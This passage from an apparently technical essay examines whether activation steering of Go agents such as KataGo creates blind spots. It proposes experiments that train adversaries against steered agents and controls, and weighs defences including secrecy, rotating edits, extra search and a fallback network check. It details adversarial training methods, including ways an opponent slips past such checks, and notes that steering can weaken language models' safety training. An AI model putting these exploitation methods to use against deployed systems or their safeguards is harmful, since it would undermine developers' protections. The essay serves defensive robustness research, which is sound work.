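- It would change the channels in every position, including the great majority that contain no ring. If the channels hold an estimate of who is winning, this might shift all evaluations by about the same amount, which would not change the move that search prefers.
- Because the sign of the channels depends on the player to move, a vector that helps on one player's turns would do harm on the other's. The edit would have to change sign with the turn.
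- A vector large enough to correct the doomed rings would probably overcorrect the safe one, where the difference was smaller.

David Wu thinks the weakness arises because the network counts the empty points next to a group by passing information along the connected stones. In a ring, the information can keep circulating, so the network counts the same points several times. If he is right, the size of the error depends on the ring, so no single constant can correct it.

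An edit that acts only when a ring is present would avoid some of this. KataGo already uses hand-written code to read ladders and gives the results to the network. Similar code could find rings and switch a vector on, but the network would still have to distinguish safe rings from ones that will be captured.

The natural first test is to copy the two channels from the board with the broken ring into the network's processing of the board with the closed ring. If the value estimate becomes correct and the policy head finds the move that saves the group, the channels influence the judgement. If only the value estimate changes, they probably just carry the result. Until someone runs this test, the activation results show where to try a repair but give little reason to expect a constant vector to work.

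### Why ordinary matches cannot decide

A new blind spot may barely change the steered agent's win rate against a standard engine, so a developer who tests the agent this way could miss it. If the agent reaches the blind spot by chance in one game out of 200, as in the earlier example, its win rate falls by at most 0.5 percentage points, or by 0.25 points if it would have lost half of those games anyway.

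In a match of 1,000 games between equal players, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. That is about three times the largest effect the blind spot could have, which is 0.5 points. For 0.5 points to equal two standard errors, the match would need 40,000 games. If the developer also has to measure the original agent's win rate against the same engine, each version needs 80,000 games.

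Even a match of that length could mislead, because it measures the total effect of the edit. If steering improves ordinary play by one point and the blind spot loses half a point, the agent appears stronger.

An opponent that can force the position in 90 percent of games wins about 90 percent of the time, so 20 games are enough to make the problem obvious.

A long match does measure how much general strength the edit has cost, and a controlled experiment needs that figure.

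### Victims for a decisive experiment

To separate the possibilities, an experimenter would train adversaries against a steered agent and several controls. Four victims are the minimum:

- the original agent
- the steered agent
- the original agent with a random vector of the same size added at the same layer
- an unedited agent weakened until it plays ordinary games as well as the steered one

The random vector shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the layer in any direction. Sandmann and his colleagues compared their chess vectors with 50 random ones, but training adversaries against 50 Go agents would take far too much compute, so the experimenter would have to use only two or three. Two vectors of equal size can also disturb the agent by different amounts. If the random vector changes far fewer moves than the steering vector, the experimenter should add a victim with a larger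 random vector that changes about as many moves as the steering vector does.

Comparing the steered agent with a weakened one shows whether adversaries do better simply because the steered agent plays worse. The easiest way to weaken an agent is to reduce its search visits, but fewer visits also make the agent easier to attack, since search protects against some exploits. Another weakened agent could keep its full search but play its second-choice move in a small share of positions. If the steered agent is easier to exploit than both weakened agents, a general loss of strength is an unlikely explanation.

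### Opponents

Each victim would then meet four opponents. Games against a fixed engine measure the victim's ordinary strength. An existing adversary, used without further training, shows whether a known attack still works. A fine-tuned copy of that adversary shows how much training it takes to restore the attack. A newly trained adversary can look for weaknesses that earlier attacks did not use.

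The new adversary should start from random weights. Tseng and colleagues usually started from the finished cyclic adversary, and sometimes from an early version of it to find more varied attacks. Both versions had trained against the unedited program, so starting from them might bias the new attacks towards that program's weaknesses.

A random start may not be enough, because the cyclic weakness could still be the easiest to find. The experimenter could repeat the approach that exposed the cyclic attack and block the known weakness first. For example, the training program could count any win by capturing a ring as a loss for the adversary. The adversary would then have to find another way to win, and the experimenter could compare how long that takes against the steered agent and the original.

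The attacks must be the same for all victims, with equal computation, search effort and access to the victim's network. *Reinforcement Learning* is a useful precedent from the video game Street Fighter. It used one learning algorithm to train opponents against several frozen agents, repeated the training with three random seeds, and measured each side of the screen separately. An agent trained in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all of the agents trained in two-player mode. This method can therefore reveal differences between agents even when exploitability cannot be calculated exactly.

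### What to measure

The main result would be a graph of the adversary's win rate against its training computation, with a curve for each victim. Each level of search should have its own graph, for example at 1, 64, 512, 4,096 and 65,536 visits. If the adversary needs half as much training to reach a 50 percent win rate against the steered agent as against the original, the edit has made the agent easier to exploit at that win rate.

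Tseng and colleagues define the cost of an attack similarly, but require that the adversary use no more computation per move than the victim. An adversary with 600 visits does not meet this condition against a victim with one, so the experimenter should also test the adversary without search against the one-visit victim.

They also suggest measuring how quickly the victim's results improve as it searches more, both against the adversary and against a copy of itself whose search effort stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary, the adversary is exploiting a mistake that search has trouble correcting.

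The horizontal axis should show computation on a logarithmic scale. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their adversary against a defended KataGo network, its win rate at 4,096 visits rose by roughly the same amount each time the computation grew by the same factor. It reached 47 percent after about 1,155 GPU-days, and they guessed that 90 percent would take about 10,000. Researchers who stopped at 1,000 GPU-days could easily mistake a slow attack for a failed one.

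Individual training runs are also unreliable. A crash during the same run made the win rate drop sharply, and it took many training steps to recover. In the nine-round experiment by Tseng and colleagues, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did rather badly against the victims they had trained to beat. The ninth adversary later beat all of those victims, even when the victims searched deeply, so the earlier results could have made them look more robust than they were. The researchers concluded that the earlier adversaries had become stuck during training. Several adversaries should therefore be trained against each victim, and every adversary should play every victim.

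Tseng and colleagues played a full set of matches between adversaries and victims, and the adversaries usually also beat victims from earlier rounds. For a steered agent, the most important match is between the original agent and an adversary trained against the steered one. If the adversary loses to the original, it may have found a weakness that the edit created.

But the adversary may also have adapted to the steered agent's habits, as the fine-tuned adversary did when its win rate against the original KataGo fell to 55.8 percent. To check, the experimenter can train the adversary a little longer against the original agent and see whether its win rate recovers quickly. The experimenter can also find the last position in each lost game where the steered agent could still have won, and let the original agent choose a move there with the same number of visits. If the original also makes a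 losing move, it has the same blind spot. If it finds a winning move in most of these positions, the edit has probably created a new blind spot.

An expert would have to confirm some of these positions by hand, because even KataGo's deepest searches can misjudge rings.

### What each outcome would look like

The numbers in the table below are invented. In this example, an existing adversary wins 60 percent of games against the original agent, and a new adversary needs 1,000 GPU-days of training to do equally well. The two training columns give the GPU-days needed to win 60 percent of games against the steered agent. The last column gives the share of the steered agent's losing mistakes that the original agent would also make.

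| Effect of the edit | Existing adversary's wins (%) | Fine-tuning needed | New training needed | New adversary's wins against the original (%) | Same mistake by the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practical difference | 59 | 5 | 1,000 | 58 | 95 |
| New blind spot | 58 | 5 | 200 | 5 | 10 |
| Old blind spot easier to reach | 85 | 0 | 400 | 30 | 90 |
| Broken attack | 10 | 60 | 1,000 | 50 | 90 |
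| Repaired blind spot | 5 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | – | – |

A new adversary needs less training if the edit creates a blind spot or makes an old one easier to reach. These two cases differ most in the last column, because the original agent handles the positions well if the blind spot is new and badly if it is old. If the edit breaks an existing attack, the existing adversary fails at first but recovers after a little fine-tuning.

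A repair is the hardest result to establish. The dashes in the table mean that no adversary succeeded, so there were no lost games to examine. The adversaries may have failed because the agent no longer had the blind spot, or because their training got stuck. The experimenter could check directly whether the steered network evaluates many different rings correctly, including some that were not used to build the vector. Even if the edit repaired the original weakness, a new adversary might succeed with an unrelated attack.

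The controls affect how to interpret every row. If the agent with the random vector gives the same results as the steered agent, the cause is the disturbance, not the playing style the steering vector was meant to produce. If the weakened agents give the same results, the edit has probably just made the agent worse at Go.

A single steering vector might also both break the existing attack and create a new blind spot. For example, a developer who tested only the existing adversary could see that adversary's win rate fall from 60 to 10 percent and conclude that steering had made the agent safer, even though a new adversary might need only a fifth of the usual training to beat the agent.

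### Cost

The full experiment would take a lot of compute. The original cyclic adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days to train. Three such runs against each of four victims would take about 27,000 GPU-days, which is more than it took to train the KataGo network that the original adversary attacked. Fine-tuning and additional controls would add to this.

A smaller version could begin with victims that do not search. The early version of the cyclic adversary needed 164 GPU-days to beat KataGo without search, so twelve runs of similar length would take about 2,000 GPU-days. Testing without search would probably exaggerate the danger, since search corrects many of the errors that such an adversary could exploit. But if the steered agent were no easier to beat than the controls at this stage, there would be less reason to do the larger runs.

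Testing on smaller boards might save more effort, because games are shorter and the experimenter could check important positions more thoroughly. KataGo trains on several board sizes, and Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer program misjudged rings even on an 11 × 11 board. An edit might not have the same effect on a full-size board, so any new blind spot would need to be tested again there.

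## Using a steered agent against opponents who adapt

Few developers would have the resources to run such an experiment before every release, but there are less demanding ways to make a steered agent harder to exploit, and six seem worth considering. Nobody appears to have tested any of them on a steered Go or chess agent, so most of the evidence comes from attacks on KataGo and experiments with steered robots.

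### Keeping the edit secret

A developer can run the steered network on a private server that returns only moves. This removes gray-box access, so the adversary's search can no longer look up how likely the victim is to make each reply. Limiting the number of games per day slows an attacker further. By the earlier estimate, the shortest run that produced a larger-ring attack on KataGo took about 350,000 games, which would take more than nine years at 100 games a day.

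An attacker can recover some of the lost access by imitating the victim. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) describes training one network to copy the victim's behaviour, then training an adversary on the copy's predictions. The experiments used four simulated physical contests, including sumo wrestling. Wang and colleagues note that the imitation took tens of millions of time steps, and they expect Go to need even more if the copy starts from random weights. A copy that starts from the public, unsteered network should need far fewer.

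Opponents can learn the style of play much sooner. Suppose the original agent chooses a sharp move over a quiet one half of the time, and the steered agent does so 60 percent of the time. After 100 such choices, the difference is about two standard errors. If five such choices come up per game, an observer needs about 20 games to suspect that the agent has been edited. The observer would still have to find a blind spot, but the style suggests where to look.

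Keeping a steered agent's network private does little to protect it from weaknesses it shares with public programs. Tseng and colleagues report that cyclic attacks also work against FineArt and Golaxy, two Go programs whose networks are private. An attacker can develop an attack on a public program and then try it on a private one.

### Rotating between edits

The developer could also prepare several steering vectors and pick one at random before each game, so an adversary would have to do well against the whole mixture. The table gives invented win rates, in percent, for three adversaries against an agent with two possible edits.

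| Adversary | Against edit A | Against edit B | Against a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against A | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Trained against B | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Uses a blind spot that A and B share | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Rotation works well against the two specialised adversaries, and adding more edits makes it work better. If an adversary wins 90 percent of games against one edit and 10 percent against each of the others, its average win rate across k edits is 10 + 80/k percent, or 26 percent with five edits. Adding edits does not help against the third adversary if all the edits leave the same blind spot.

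Attacks on KataGo have produced both patterns. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against an early KataGo checkpoint and another against the newest network. Each did better against the network it had trained on, at every amount of search tested. But the ninth adversary in the nine-round experiment beat every version of the victim. Two edits of the same network probably share more blind spots than those retrained victims did.

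An opponent may also work out which edit is active. If an attacker has an adversary for each edit and identifies the active one from the opening moves in 80 percent of games, the attacker wins 74 percent of games in this example, even though the edit was chosen at random. Changing the edit during the game would make it harder to identify, but the agent might start plans and not finish them.

Rotation also conflicts with the purpose of most steering. A developer who wants an aggressive agent can only rotate between vectors that make it aggressive, and these may well have similar side effects.

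Ordinary randomness is not enough to protect the agent either. The cyclic adversary beat KataGo even though KataGo already draws its final move from probabilities based on visit counts and evaluates the current position in randomly chosen rotations and reflections.

Tseng and colleagues suggest changing the victim while an adversary is still learning to exploit it. A developer could replace the steering vector once the agent starts to lose repeatedly in the same way. This would help little against an attacker who trains on a private copy, because the developer sees no losses until the attack is ready.

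### Searching more

Extra search corrects bad priors better than bad value estimates, and how much it helps also depends on the network's existing weaknesses. After fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues' adversary won 47 percent of games against a KataGo network that had trained on cyclic positions and was using 4,096 visits. When that network used 100,000 visits, the adversary won 17.5 percent. That figure comes from only 40 games, so the true rate could be from about 7 to 33 percent, but the drop is still clear. The original network, which lacked this training, still lost most of its games when using 10 million visits.

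Increasing search from 4,096 to 100,000 visits per move takes about 24 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo remained vulnerable even at 10 million visits, about a hundred times as many as ELF OpenGo used even in tournament games against professionals.

More search by the victim also increases the computation needed to train an attacker, because the victim takes longer over every move of the training games. When Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary against the final victim of the nine rounds, raising the victim's search from 256 to 1,024 visits slightly more than quadrupled the training computation. A developer who can run the extra search on every move therefore makes the attack require more computation, even if the blind spot remains.

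However, more search may weaken the style the developer wanted. If a vector makes an agent aggressive mainly by raising the priors of attacking moves, a longer search will reject more of those moves when they are unsound. The agent becomes safer partly because the steering affects its play less. A developer should therefore measure the style again with the amount of search the released agent will use.

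### Adjusting the edit to the position

A constant vector acts at full strength even where it does harm. Two studies of robots tested edits that change with the situation.

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. They wanted the arm to move higher or faster while still completing its task. Their constant edit set ten of the network's activations, chosen for their link to motion, to a fixed number. The regulated edit recalculated that number at every step:

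a = K₁ e + K₂ (sum of e so far) + K₃ (change in e)

Here e is the gap between the desired and current height or speed, and the K's are fixed weights. The edit gets stronger if the gap persists and weaker if the gap is closing rapidly, which helps prevent overshooting. Babu and colleagues trained a second controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both achieving the desired movement and completing the task.

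The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed over four groups of tasks.

| Edit | Steering height | Steering speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Constant, at 5 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Constant, at 10 | 71.3 | 57.9 |
| Constant, at 20 | 27.4 | 1.9 |
| Regulated by the formula | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| Regulated by the trained controller | 73.9 | 76.1 |

Strong constant steering severely hurt performance, but mild constant steering did little harm. The results make the regulated edits look more effective than they were, because the edits barely changed the arm's movement on these tasks. Its average speed was about 14.2 centimetres per second both without steering and with the trained controller. That controller had also trained separately on each task, which may explain why it completed more of them.

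A second set of simulated tasks gives better evidence that regulation can change behaviour while preserving performance. The trained controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 centimetres per second, and success rose from 40 to 48.9 percent. Strong constant steering raised the speed more, to 25.2 centimetres per second, but cut success to 14.9 percent.

Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, steered a network that flies eight small drones to their goals around obstacles. A trained controller scaled and shifted selected features of the network, choosing new amounts at each step. When the drones had to fly in square formations, this reduced the average formation error from 0.280 to 0.086, while the share of drones that reached their goals safely hardly changed, from 99.7 to 99.4 percent. A fixed edit increased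 the formation error to 0.466, and no drone reached its goal safely.

Another version could only add numbers to the features, as a steering vector with varying strength would. It held the formation almost as well, with an error of 0.096, but only 81.4 percent of the drones reached their goals safely. This suggests that varying the strength of an edit may not be enough to avoid its side effects.

Neither study had an opponent. In a game, a controller would need a signal for when to weaken the edit, and the opponent influences most of the available signals. For example, a developer might set the controller to weaken an aggressive vector when the agent's estimated winning chances fall. But KataGo's estimate stays high through most of a cyclic attack, so the controller would leave the edit at full strength until it was too late.

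An opponent could also learn which positions make the controller strengthen the edit and try to reach them during play. If the controller follows fixed rules, an adversary can train against the agent and controller together in the usual way.

### Falling back on the unedited network

A developer could also use the original network to check the steered one, but no one appears to have published a test of this proposal on a game-playing agent.

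Before playing a move, the agent would evaluate the resulting position with both networks. If, for example, the steered network gives the agent an 80 percent chance of winning and the original gives it 35 percent, the agent would discard the move and use the original network to choose one, with a full search if time allows. The check has to come before the move because switching networks afterward can't undo an unsound queen sacrifice.

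This rule targets blind spots that the edit creates in the value head. If the original network evaluates a position accurately and the steered one is badly wrong, comparing their evaluations will show the disagreement. One extra evaluation per move adds little computation to a search of thousands of positions, although a short search with the original network would be more reliable.

The developer would have to set the threshold using ordinary games. Because a uniform shift in the evaluations is harmless, the developer should first subtract the average difference between the networks. If the agent makes 150 moves per game, a threshold that raises a false alarm in one position out of 1,000 would still interrupt about one game in seven. A higher threshold would interrupt fewer games but miss more mistakes.

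The rule fails when both networks make the same mistake, as they probably would about a ring-shaped group. Wang and colleagues found that the cyclic adversary's own value estimates changed more slowly than KataGo's and were less confident. A developer who has trained such an adversary might catch some of these mistakes by using its value head as an additional alarm, at least against attacks similar to the one it learned.

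The comparison can also miss a series of small errors. If each move lowers the agent's winning chances by two percentage points, no single drop will exceed a 20-point threshold, but the agent may still drift into a lost position.

### Training an adversary before release

The most direct precaution is to train an adversary against the agent before release. The agent should have the same steering vector, layer, strength and search settings in this test as it will have when released. Changing any of these produces a different agent, which needs a new test.

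Ordinary use is a poor substitute for testing against trained adversaries. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either of its weaknesses before the team trained its adversaries.

The developer can start with tests that take almost no effort. Wang and colleagues tried a script that played random legal moves and passed whenever passing would win. A KataGo checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training lost every game to this script when playing without search, but was much harder to beat with four search visits per move. A steered agent that fails this test is not ready for release, though few will fail it.

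The next step is to run existing adversaries against the steered agent. The developer can then use MADRID, the training-free search from *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, to look for positions the agent plays badly. Training a new adversary comes last because it takes by far the most compute. If a developer offers four styles at five strengths each, fine-tuning an adversary against each of the 20 agents would take 5,860 GPU-days, at 293 GPU-days per agent. Fine-tuning would make sense only for the agents that face the greatest risk and those whose moves differ most from the original's.

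If an adversary succeeds, the developer can weaken the vector, replace it or retrain the network. This often stops that adversary, but Tseng and colleagues found over nine rounds that training the adversary further usually produces a new attack that works, so the developer needs to attack the repaired agent again. If the new adversary fails, that at least rules out an easy win for anyone using the same method and amount of computation.

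Research on language models gives another reason to test each edit. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering for a benign purpose could make a model more vulnerable to adversarial users, although some vectors made it less so. As with a steered Go agent, a developer edits a network for a harmless reason and other people then look for inputs it handles badly. But these studies measured whether models kept to their safety training, and the models had no tree search to correct their errors. An adversarial user also needs only one harmful answer, whereas a Go opponent has to win a whole game through legal moves. The findings therefore can't be used to predict how much easier a steered Go agent would be to beat.

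### Matching the precautions to the opponents

Most casual players play a few games and have little reason to search for an exploit. Testing the agent with simple scripts, existing adversaries and a match against an ordinary engine is probably enough. A rare blind spot does little harm, and players may even enjoy finding one.

Rated play against many people is riskier because once one player finds a weakness and shares it, hundreds can exploit it. The Go expert who beat the strongest bot on the KGS server with the cyclic attack also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional would almost never lose with that advantage.

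The problem may not show in the bot's overall record while only a few players use the exploit, but those players gain higher ratings than they could earn against other people. The operator should therefore look for repeated losses of the same kind, especially to players with low ratings. Keeping the steering vector private and rotating edits would help slow the spread of an exploit that depends on one edit.

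Repeated contests for money or prestige call for stronger measures, because a motivated opponent may train for months and may already have a copy of the steered network. The developer should assume gray-box access, train several adversaries against the exact agent, and use as much search as the time limit allows. If the contest doesn't require the steered style, the unedited network would be safer, preferably a version that has trained against known attacks. It can still have weaknesses, but it won't have any that the edit would have added.
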